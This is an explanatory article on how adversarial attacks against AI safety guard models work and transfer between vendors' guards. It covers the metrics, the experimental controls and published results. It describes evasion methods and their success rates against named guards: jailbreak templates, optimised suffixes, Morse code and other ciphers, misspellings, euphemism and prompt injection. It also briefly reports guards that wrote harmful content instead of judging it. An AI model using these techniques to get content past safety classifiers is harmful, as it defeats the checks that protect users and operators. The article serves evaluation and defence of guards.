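# Transfer of adversarial attacks across guard models from different vendors

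## What guard models are and how an attack on one can reach another

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a text or an image breaks a safety policy. Companies run guard models alongside chatbots and other AI systems to catch harmful requests and answers that the systems' own training fails to stop. Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba, OpenAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI publish guards that anyone can download. Microsoft and OpenAI offer moderation as an online service.

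An adversarial attack on a guard is a deliberate change to a harmful text that makes the guard judge it safe when it would otherwise flag it. The attack transfers if the same changed text also gets past a second guard that the attacker did not prepare it for. Transfer matters to attackers because they often have no direct access to the guard they want to get past. It also matters to operators, many of whom hope a second guard will catch what the first one misses.

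### Where a guard sits

Guards do two related jobs, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls prompt moderation and response moderation. Prompt moderation checks whether a user's request is unsafe and can stop it before it reaches the protected model. Response moderation checks whether the model's answer is unsafe given the request. Operators can use one guard for both, since many guards switch jobs when the wording of their instructions changes. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these defences, adds a position inside the protected model, where a detector reads the model's internal state as it computes. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard checks an answer token by token while the model is still writing it.

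A guard's position changes what an attacker has to achieve. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the protected model still produces harmful content. A request that meets a guard at the front must therefore get past it and stay intelligible enough to draw a harmful answer. Heavy scrambling can get a request past the guard but leave it too garbled to draw that answer. A guard at the back reads the protected model's answer, which the attacker can shape only indirectly. Experiments on guards often leave out the protected model. For instance, Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, fed altered requests straight to 15 guard models, so their rates measure how many requests got past the guards, not how many would have produced a harmful answer.

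### Three designs

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most well-known guards are language models that a vendor has fine-tuned, or trained further, to give a safety verdict. Meta set this pattern in December 2023 with *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023), which fine-tuned the general-purpose model Llama 2 7B on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's red team. Each input to Llama Guard contains the policy, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI system, the conversation, and a description of the answer format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a line naming the violated categories.

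Other vendors have built guards with the same overall design but different components. The table lists recent examples, with their sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Guard | Vendor | Built on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Meta | Llama 4 | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B, 27B) | Google | Gemma 2 | Yes or no for one stated policy |
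| WildGuard (7B) | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B | Separate labels for harmful request, harmful response and refusal |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with category |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 (8B) | IBM | Granite | Yes or no for one stated risk |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B, 120B) | OpenAI | gpt-oss | A conclusion with written reasoning |
| Shieldstral 1.0 (3B) | Mistral | Ministral 3 | Yes or no to a policy question, read as a score |

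Llama Guard 4 classifies images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page. The details for WildGuard come from the model descriptions in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Google's later *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, but developers of rival text guards still compare them with the 2024 ShieldGemma models. IBM's newest guard dates from April 2026, according to its listing in the Ollama model library. Much of the published attack research used earlier versions of these guards, especially Llama Guard 3.

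The vendors differ most in where they put the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that takes the operator's own policy as input along with the content, reasons about both, and returns a conclusion. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) describes a similar guard, but the operator writes the policy as a yes/no question and the guard answers with a single token.

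All of these guards are language models, so they can generate text other than a verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts and found that two, one from NVIDIA and one from IBM, sometimes wrote the harmful content instead of judging it.

Encoder classifiers are usually much smaller than language-model guards. An encoder reads the whole text at once and assigns scores to a set of labels, without generating any text. Meta's Prompt Guard, now in its second version (Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*), and the detector from the security company ProtectAI are both encoders. They check for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions, and may not cover plainly worded harmful requests. But an encoder's size no longer reliably indicates what it can cover. *GLiGuard*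 (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) puts the definitions of the task and its labels into the input of a 0.3B encoder, which classifies harm categories and jailbreak strategies together, with accuracy close to that of language-model guards 23 to 90 times its size.

The third group is hosted moderation services, which customers can reach only through the vendor's API. When Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with them in 2023, OpenAI's service returned yes/no labels and a probability for each of eleven categories, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each of four. "Hosted" describes only how customers reach the model, which may well be an ordinary classifier. OpenAI explained that it trains the classifiers behind its moderation service on thousands of labelled examples, so they learn the policy indirectly from the labels and are never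 given its text. A vendor can also replace a hosted model at any time, so each measurement describes the model in use on the date of the test.

### How a guard turns probabilities into a verdict

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A guard needs only two of them, at the place where its answer begins. Write $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $p_{\text{safe}}$ for the probabilities of the two verdict words and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$ for their logits. The score is

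$$s = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{unsafe}} + p_{\text{safe}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

and the guard flags the text if $s$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose "unsafe" has probability 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over irrelevant words. Then $s = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 flags the text and one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through.

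The right-hand form of the equation is the one that matters to an attacker because it contains only the gap between two logits. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack works once "safe" is more probable than "unsafe", but at 0.1, "safe" has to be nine times as probable, so a text that barely passes at 0.5 will fail at 0.1.

Vendors calculate the score in slightly different ways. Google's formula in *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses "Yes" and "No" and adds two constants, one that flattens the probabilities and one that pulls the score towards one half. At the values Google used in its own tests, neither constant has any effect and the formula reduces to the simple ratio. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, add up the probabilities of all variants of "yes" and of "no" among the 20 most likely tokens before taking the ratio. The code published with Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*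 uses the most likely variant of each word and compares the result with 0.5. A recent guard, LLaDA-Guard, introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, uses a different method. It evaluates which of the two labels better accounts for the judged text, whereas the others predict the label from the text.

These settings can greatly change a guard's behaviour. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests to a chatbot, *ShieldGemma* reports an F1 of 0.694 for the 9B model (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were right; 1 is perfect). Padhi and colleagues at IBM measured 0.181 for the same model on the same benchmark. Google's team combined six policies and picked the best threshold after seeing the results, whereas IBM's supplied only the policy on dangerous content and took the model's first word as the verdict. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a setting with a similar effect.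 Its strict mode counts the middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8B model scores higher on ToxicChat in loose mode (82.8 against 68.9 out of 100) but higher on NVIDIA's Aegis test set in strict mode (91.4 against 76.0). Two experiments that report attacks on "ShieldGemma" may therefore have attacked guards that behave very differently.

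### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker does

A white-box attacker has the guard's weights and can calculate how each possible change to a text would affect the score. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the results. Some guards return a probability, which shows whether an attempt came close, while others return only "safe" or "unsafe". A no-access attacker cannot query the guard, usually because it runs hidden inside a product, and has to prepare the attack on another model without knowing whether it will work on the guard.

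That other model is called a surrogate, and good candidates are free to download. Bassani and Sanchez found that Meta's Llama Guard series made up 87 percent of all guard downloads up to February 2025 from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. If a guard takes its policy as an input, an attacker with the weights knows nearly everything about it except the operator's policy and threshold, which stay private.

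The attacks themselves fall into a few recurring types:

- A suffix is a string added to the end of a harmful request, usually found by automated search, that pushes the verdict towards "safe".
- A jailbreak template is a reusable piece of text, often a role-play or a set of pretended rules, into which any harmful request can go.
- Character changes leave the request in place and alter its spelling, through typos, inserted spaces, look-alike symbols or ciphers.
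- Prompt injection is text phrased as an instruction, which the model reading it follows when it should have treated it as material to judge.

Attackers developed most of these attacks against chatbots, and researchers later used them against guards. Prompt injection is especially well suited to attacking language-model guards, because the policy and the suspect text reach the model in one continuous input. Inan and colleagues warned when they released Llama Guard that such attacks "could alter or bypass its intended use". A conventional encoder with fixed labels has no instructions in its input to override, though an attacker can still mislead it in other ways.

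### From image classifiers to pairs of guards

The idea that an attack on one model may work on another is older than guard models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2013) altered images too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images, including some networks with a different number of layers and some trained on a separate half of the data. This was surprising because one might have expected each network to have its own accidental blind spots.

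In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow used the observation to develop an attack method. They built classifiers of handwritten digits on Amazon's and Google's hosted services, sent each about 800 queries, trained a substitute model on the answers, and created adversarial images against the substitute. Amazon's classifier got 96 percent of these images wrong and Google's got 89 percent wrong. The classifiers had nothing to do with moderation, but anyone attacking a hosted guard today is in the same position as these researchers were.

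In 2023, a search method called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) applied the same idea to language models, producing suffixes that Wang and colleagues describe as transferring across models and prompts. The image figures are not a reliable guide to guards, however, because an attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly but can change text only in whole tokens. Guards also differ in how they split text into tokens and in the policies they apply.

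Suppose a buyer runs two guards, an exchange goes through only if both clear it, and a certain attack gets 10 percent of harmful requests past each guard alone. If the guards' failures are unrelated, 1 percent of the requests get past both. If both guards fail on the same requests, 10 percent still get through, and the second guard adds cost, delay and false alarms without stopping any of the attacks the first one missed. Published scores for each guard on its own don't show which case applies. To find out, the buyer would need to test both guards on the same attacked texts and calculate the transfer rate, the share of texts clearing the first guard that also clear the second. Choosing different vendors doesn't guarantee unrelated failures, because their guards can share training data or a base model. For example, NVIDIA's Llama Guard Defensive and Meta's original Llama Guard are both built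 on Llama 2 7B.

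## How transfer between guards is measured

Testing two guards on the same attacked texts yields several rates, and they answer different questions. Let $H$ be a set of harmful requests that guards A and B both flag in their original wording. For each request $x$ in $H$, let $x_A$ be the version that an attacker has tuned to get past A. The attack success rate on A is the share of requests that A clears after the attack:

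$$\text{ASR}_A = \frac{|\{x \in H : \text{A clears } x_A\}|}{|H|}$$

The transfer rate leaves out the attempts that failed on A:

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{|\{x \in H : \text{A and B both clear } x_A\}|}{|\{x \in H : \text{A clears } x_A\}|}$$

Joint evasion counts the texts that both guards clear as a share of all the requests:

$$J = \frac{|\{x \in H : \text{A and B both clear } x_A\}|}{|H|} = \text{ASR}_A \times T_{A \to B}$$

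An operator who runs both guards needs to know $J$, because it is the share of requests that get past both. $T$ measures how much of the attacker's work on A carries over to B.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, guards A and B both flag 200 harmful requests. An attack tuned on A gets 160 of them past A, an attack success rate of 80 percent. B also fails to flag 40 of those 160, so the transfer rate is 25 percent. The joint evasion rate is 40 out of 200, or 20 percent.

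Suppose B also clears 6 of the 40 attacked texts that A still flagged. B then clears 46 of all 200 texts, or 23 percent. Some studies call this overall rate transfer too. Here it is close to the transfer rate of 25 percent (40 of the 160 texts that A cleared), but the two can differ widely when the attack rarely works on A. If A cleared only 10 of the 200 texts and B cleared 5 of those and one other, the transfer rate would be 50 percent, but B would have cleared only 3 percent of all the texts. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, avoid the ambiguity in their work on chatbots by calling a jailbreak transferable only if it works on both the original model and the new one.

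To check how much of the 25 percent transfer rate is due to the tuning, the researcher adds ordinary filler text of the same length to the same 160 requests. B clears 24 of them, or 15 percent, so the tuning explains only 10 of the 25 percentage points.

The 10-point difference could be luck, depending on how much the two groups of passing requests overlap. If all 24 requests that passed with filler are among the 40 that passed with the tuned text, then 16 passed only with the tuned text and none passed only with filler, which would almost never happen by chance. If the groups don't overlap, 40 passed only with the tuned text and 24 only with filler, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study publishes only totals.

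### Transfer matrices

With more than two guards, researchers usually arrange the results in a transfer matrix. Each row is a source, the guard the attacker tuned against, and each column is a target, the guard that judges the resulting inputs. The diagonal shows how well each attack works on the guard it was tuned against. The matrix need not be symmetrical, since inputs tuned on guard A differ from those tuned on guard B. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), where the attack made image guards flag harmless pictures, the diagonal ran from 75.6 to 85.9 percent and every other cell was below 4 percent.

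High numbers off the diagonal are harder to interpret. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on the chatbot Vicuna-7B, one at a time. They tuned prompts for 100 harmful requests against each safeguard, then tried each set on the other six. The table shows part of their matrix, and each cell gives the share of the 100 requests that drew a harmful answer. The likelihood filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. The perturbation aggregator runs the chatbot on several copies of the prompt with some characters swapped and takes the majority result.

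| Prompts tuned against | Likelihood filter | Perturbation aggregator | Guard model (8B) | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Guard model (8B) | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

Prompts tuned against the guard model succeeded 78 percent of the time behind the likelihood filter and exactly as often with no safeguard. The filter blocked none of the 800 prompts in the experiment, so the 78 percent is not evidence of transfer. Without the last column, a reader could easily conclude that the filter and the guard model share a weakness.

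Only 3 of the 100 prompts tuned against the guard model succeeded, so a transfer rate from it, as defined above, would be based on three prompts. The low success rate is also specific to one kind of attack, which recombined stock sentences around each request. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model rewrite the requests instead, 19 percent succeeded despite the guard, with a median of 24 attempts per request, compared with 720 for the original attack.

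### What "works on both guards" can mean

An operator with two guards mainly needs to know whether the same attacked text evades both. The transfer rate and joint evasion measure this.

A weaker claim is that the same method gets past both guards once the attacker has re-tuned it for each. This produces a different text for each guard, and B may well flag the one made for A. The two claims are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work described safeguards as failing "on the same inputs" when each had been tested on different prompts.

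Re-tuned attacks can also make safeguards look more alike than they are, because some requests are easy to get answered whichever safeguard is in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked for this by running their attack three times with no safeguard. The lists of successful requests from any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so two safeguards agreed about as closely as two attacks on an unprotected chatbot. Adjusting for each request's difficulty removed 71 percent of the association.

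The weakest claim is that each guard misses at least one attack in a large set. With enough attempts, this is true of almost any guard. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The method with the higher rate had 392 attempts at each request, and the other had one. If each attempt works 1 percent of the time, the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98 percent. The researchers also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once.

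A guard usually gives the same text nearly the same score each time, so an attacker gets extra chances by varying the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has 50 jailbreak templates and each has an independent 5 percent chance of getting a given request past a given guard. For each guard alone, at least one template succeeds on $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92 percent, of requests. But a single template gets past both guards only 0.25 percent of the time, so at least one template gets past both on just $1 - 0.9975^{50}$, or 12 percent, of requests. Reporting that both guards fail on 92 percent of requests would be accurate for each guard separately, but it would mislead the operator of a system in which the same text must get past both.

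### Controls

Researchers need to start with requests that both guards flag without an attack, or they will count the second guard's ordinary misses as transfer. For example, in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. An attack on WildGuard that had no effect on Llama Guard 3 would still seem to transfer on the 19 requests that Llama Guard 3 had already missed. The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten requests that a jailbreak benchmark had filed under prohibited political activities and found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, so a guard that clears the other nine may be right.

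Researchers need to alter harmless texts in the same way as harmful ones, because a guard that flags anything unusual will seem to resist every attack that makes text look unusual, while also flagging harmless texts from ordinary users. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), a detector built to catch one kind of inserted text flagged 87.5 percent of harmless content with the same insertion. Researchers also need to compare this rate with the rate for unaltered harmless texts, since some guards often flag even these. Wang and colleagues found one that flagged more than 20 percent of the requests in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

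Even untuned filler can change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models set up as guards. The verdict changed in 3 to 24 percent of cases, depending on the guard, and on average 72 percent of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive, with about 22 percent of the requests going from flagged to cleared. Random passages caused fewer changes than relevant ones on Llama Guard 3 and the gpt-oss models but more on Llama Guard 4, so a filler result from one guard can't be assumed to hold for another.

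Other models hardly react to filler. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Text tuned on a few documents reversed Jev's verdict on 43 percent of new documents, while a neutral note reversed none, so the tuning clearly caused the reversals.

The last control checks that the altered request still gets a harmful answer from the protected model. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), an attack replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms until they no longer resembled known jailbreaks. Only 48 then passed the input guard, and 20 of those worked on the chatbot behind it. The success rate was 4.9 percent for the original prompts and 1.4 percent for the reworded ones. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports similar results for image generators, where most prompts tuned to get past the filter had lost their harmful meaning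 and produced safe pictures.

The same check can show when blocking prompts made no difference. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their experiment with Llama 2, a detector that reads the chatbot's internal state blocked 514 of 800 attacked prompts. Results were almost identical without the detector, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Checking answers can also introduce error, because researchers usually have a language model judge whether each answer is harmful. If the judge recognises a share $t$ of the harmful answers and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the harmless ones, a true success rate $\alpha$ will on average be measured as $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The measured rates are 46 and 60 percent, because the judge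 makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

### Refusals by the guard and refusals by the model

When a protected chatbot refuses a request, either the guard blocked it or the chatbot itself declined. Many evaluations count only total refusals and credit them all to the guard. Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately. Whenever a guard blocked a request, it replaced the chatbot's answer with a fixed sentence, so an exact match to that sentence identified a block. A language model then identified refusals among the remaining answers. The guard's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

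One study placed WildGuard in front of two open models that accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. In its text tests, it disguised 100 harmful requests in two ways, as a programming exercise and as a problem in formal logic. WildGuard's share of the refusals ranged from none to nearly all, even though the guard, the chatbots and the set of requests stayed the same.

| What WildGuard read | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the chatbot | Guard's share |
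|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can easily occur in an evaluation but not in real use, where a guard that could read the original request would already have defeated the disguise. Zhang and colleagues found that the most widely used benchmark of image-based jailbreaks stores the original and attacked texts side by side without marking which is which, though they found no published result inflated by this. In a transfer study, confusing the two would invalidate the result, because anyone who tuned disguised texts on A and then gave B the originals would report almost no transfer without having tested the attack on B.

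The middle row shows how the chatbot's refusals can distort a transfer rate. With the programming disguise on InternVL3-8B, WildGuard blocked 28 requests and the chatbot refused 34 more. Attributing all 62 to WildGuard would give 38 requests that got past it, instead of the actual 72. The same mistake with the second guard would count requests it had cleared as blocked. A transfer study therefore needs to record each guard's verdicts separately from the chatbot's answers.

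Another of their tests left the request undisguised but presented it as a picture of the words instead of as text. WildGuard's blocks fell from 100 to 0 and Llama Guard 3's from 81 to 0, while GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts images, blocked 99 either way. By the formula above, the transfer rate between WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 is 100 percent. But that rate does not reflect a shared flaw in judgment, because neither guard accepts images and so neither received the request. Both also cleared every harmless picture.

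Zhang and colleagues measured how much harm a guard prevents by comparing results with and without it, because a guard's share of refusals includes requests the chatbot might have refused unaided. Disguised requests drew harmful answers 39 to 60 percent of the time without a guard and 25 to 48 percent of the time when WildGuard read the disguised versions. The reduction was 9 to 20 percentage points and was statistically significant in three of the four combinations of chatbot and disguise. When WildGuard read the original requests instead, the apparent reduction was 38 to 59 points. These figures come from one guard and two fairly small chatbots, although a second round of data collection gave nearly the same split between blocks and refusals.

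## Jailbreak templates and reworded requests tried on many guards

Much of the evidence on guards from different vendors comes from experiments that test many guards on the same altered requests and report one total for each guard. In one of the broadest, Bassani and Sanchez tested thirteen guard models from Meta, IBM, Google, NVIDIA and an academic group, along with Mistral's general-purpose 7B model under two sets of instructions. Each of these fifteen setups judged 100 safe requests and 100 unsafe ones from SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous questions. With the original wording, the two ShieldGemma models missed 26 and 28 of the unsafe requests, and every other model missed 14 or fewer.

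The researchers then altered the requests in ways that ranged from typos to automatically optimised suffixes. As a control, they made most of the same changes to the safe requests.

### Eighty-four public templates

The template test used 84 jailbreak templates from a public collection, with every request placed in every template, giving 8,400 unsafe texts per model. The table shows seven of the fifteen models. MD-Judge is the academic guard.

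| Guard | Unsafe requests missed in plain wording | Missed in a template, on average | Missed in at least one template | Safe requests flagged in a template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 1% | 10% | 100% | 8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 28% | 29% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama Guard Permissive (NVIDIA) | 6% | 5% | 100% | 18% |
| Llama Guard Defensive (NVIDIA) | 0% | 0% | 6% | 52% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B (IBM) | 1% | 0% | 1% | 85% |
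| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 1% | 0% | 1% | 45% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 0% | 0% | 89% |

All 100 unsafe requests got past nine of the fifteen models in at least one template, while at most 8 got past each of the other six. The average template was much less effective, getting between 3 and 55 percent of requests past the nine vulnerable models. On ShieldGemma 9B, it worked hardly better than plain wording.

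Bassani and Sanchez do not report which templates got past which guard, so these averages do not show how the successes were distributed. Llama Guard Permissive let through about 420 of its 8,400 texts. Four templates that worked on every request would account for nearly all of those, but so would dozens that each worked occasionally. A few strong templates might well get past two guards at once, whereas scattered successes would seldom occur on the same text.

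An attacker who tries 84 templates on a request could often get past two guards even if their failures were unrelated. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10 percent of the texts and ShieldGemma 9B missed 29 percent, so with unrelated failures, a given text would get past both 2.9 percent of the time. At least one of the 84 templates would then work on $1 - 0.971^{84}$, or 92 percent, of requests. Even with unrelated failures, the true figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others.

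The six resistant models were the four Granite Guardians, Llama Guard Defensive and MD-Judge. They flagged between 22 and 89 percent of the safe requests in the same templates, which suggests that they often reacted to the template rather than the request. This could be useful, since some templates tell a chatbot to drop its rules and an operator may want to block them whatever they contain. But it gives little assurance that a guard would catch a harmful request in a template it does not recognise.

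### A known template, reworded

DeepInception is a published template that asks a chatbot to imagine stories nested inside other stories. Bassani and Sanchez tried it in five fictional settings and counted a request as successful if it got through in any of them. The original template got at most 2 percent of unsafe requests past the Granite models, and the ShieldGemma models missed only slightly more requests with it than without it. When the researchers reworded the template but kept its logic, success rose from 0 to 98 percent against Granite Guardian 3 2B and reached 29 to 52 percent against the other three Granite models. The miss rate rose from 27 to 87 percent for one ShieldGemma model and from 33 to 80 percent for the other.

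The researchers concluded that the training data for both families may have included the original template or something like it. The results on safe requests support this for Granite but not for ShieldGemma. Granite Guardian 3 8B, for example, flagged at least 92 percent of safe requests in every setting of the original template. ShieldGemma cleared every safe request in that template and still flagged most of the unsafe ones, whereas a guard that had merely memorised the template as dangerous would have flagged both. The new wording may also be a stronger attack, since it did better than the original on 14 of the 15 models, including some that the original already bypassed easily.

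Because every guard received the same reworded texts, the totals put limits on how far the failures overlap. If two guards clear shares $a$ and $b$ of the same texts, the share $J$ that gets past both satisfies

$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \le J \le \min(a, b)$$

In the science-fiction setting, Llama Guard 3 8B cleared 63 of the 100 texts and Granite Guardian 3 2B cleared 93. At least 56 of the 63 texts that got past Meta's guard (89 percent) therefore also got past IBM's. Each guard had missed only one request in plain wording, so ordinary misses can't explain the overlap. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B cleared 36 texts, so the totals allow an overlap with Llama Guard 3 8B of anywhere from 0 to 36.

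### Ciphers, spelling and indirect wording

When Bassani and Sanchez put 100 unsafe requests into Morse code, eleven of the fifteen models cleared them all. Those eleven included guards from Meta, IBM and Google, so every request that evaded one vendor's guard also evaded the others. The eleven also cleared every safe request in Morse code, while Granite Guardian 3 2B and Llama Guard Defensive flagged every request, safe or unsafe. Each of these models gave a default verdict on text it couldn't interpret. Pairing two guards would therefore help only if one of them defaulted to "unsafe", and a simple rule against Morse code would have the same effect with less computation.

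CodeChameleon scrambles a request and presents it as a programming task with instructions for unscrambling it. It also produced many one-sided results. The best of its eight versions got 87 percent of requests past Llama Guard 3 8B and at least 93 percent past both ShieldGemma models.

Guards can often still read requests with altered spelling, and the results for these requests differed more by vendor. The researchers put one typo in each keyword, using whichever of five kinds worked best for each request. At most 5 percent of requests got past any Granite model, compared with 20 to 56 percent for the other models. Disguising the keywords, such as by dropping their vowels or spacing out their letters, raised those figures to at most 7 percent for Granite and 30 to 69 percent for the rest. But the Granite models again flagged many harmless texts, including 41 to 91 percent of safe requests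 with missing vowels. No other model flagged more than 9 percent of those requests. The experiment did not include invisible characters.

Granite models also did well on veiled wording, missing 3 to 9 percent of unsafe requests while the others missed 21 to 51 percent. The researchers rewrote each request by hand using euphemism and metaphor, because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. This result is harder to dismiss because veiled requests contain no odd spelling or familiar template for a guard to react to. However, there was no matching set of veiled safe requests, so Granite's false-alarm rate on such language is unknown.

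Ordinary paraphrasing can change a guard's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model rephrase chatbot answers and tested six guards from Meta, IBM and Google on the paraphrases. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36 to 75 percent of answers that a guard had confidently judged unsafe, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those confidently judged safe. Round figures such as 50 and 75 percent suggest that few answers were in the unsafe group. Further training on paraphrases reduced the average rate of reversals by 45 to 81 percent, depending on the guard, with almost no loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark.

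### Suffixes of one to four tokens

Bassani and Sanchez also adapted GCG, the automated suffix search, into a white-box attack on guards, and ran the search separately for each model. Adding a single token got unsafe requests through 44.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 7 percent in plain wording. The one-token rate ranged from 8 percent on Granite Guardian 3.1 2B to 97 percent on Llama Guard 2. With four tokens, every model let through between 81 and 100 percent of unsafe requests. The Granite models let through 93 to 100 percent, although IBM had included GCG suffixes in their training data.

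All fifteen models are therefore vulnerable to optimised suffixes, but the experiment does not show whether suffixes made for one guard work on another. Each guard received only suffixes made for it, and nobody tested those made for Llama Guard on ShieldGemma or Granite.

### Public prompts and new ones

Young looked for memorisation by comparing guards' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. The new prompts mostly presented a request as research, company business or a personal emergency. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0 percent on public prompts to 33.8 percent on new ones. Young took this as a sign that guards may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledged that the new prompts might differ in other ways.

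The two sets also have different proportions of harmless prompts, which distorts the comparison for some guards. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that clears nearly everything scores much better on the public set. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. The last two columns give ranges because Young does not report how each guard handled the 10 harmless new prompts.

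| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

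The three strongest guards did catch far fewer of the new prompts. But Llama Guard 3 8B caught about the same share of both sets, so its apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

Some of the new prompts are also debatable test cases. Young's examples include a customer who asks for a late refund after a bereavement and a question about which household chemicals not to mix. A guard that clears these may be applying its policy correctly. Other prompts only tell the chatbot to abandon its rules, without asking for anything harmful. Some errors came from the two guards that sometimes answered prompts instead of judging them.

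All ten guards were tested on the same prompts, so their totals again set bounds on how many prompts any two of them both missed. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8 percent of the harmful prompts and ShieldGemma 9B caught 32.2 percent, so at least 46 percent got past both. Qwen3Guard missed 18 percent and WildGuard missed 22 percent, so the share that got past both could be anywhere from zero to 18 percent.

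*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a newer comparison of fifteen guards, gives little evidence that newer versions are simply more robust. In one of its tests on prompts, Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful prompts than the older Llama Guard 3 8B (16 percent versus 38 percent) but flagged more safe ones (24 percent versus 8 percent).

### Tuned attacks on the strongest guards

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards, including hosted services, on more than 100,000 texts based on real policies in fields such as finance, law and social media. Even without an attack, OpenAI's text moderation service flagged at most 7 percent of the harmful texts in any field, and Microsoft's at most 13 percent. The researchers attacked only the five strongest guards, using texts that all five had flagged. They began with additions such as a false announcement of a new policy or a distracting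 puzzle, then had a language model repeatedly revise these additions based on a guard's verdicts.

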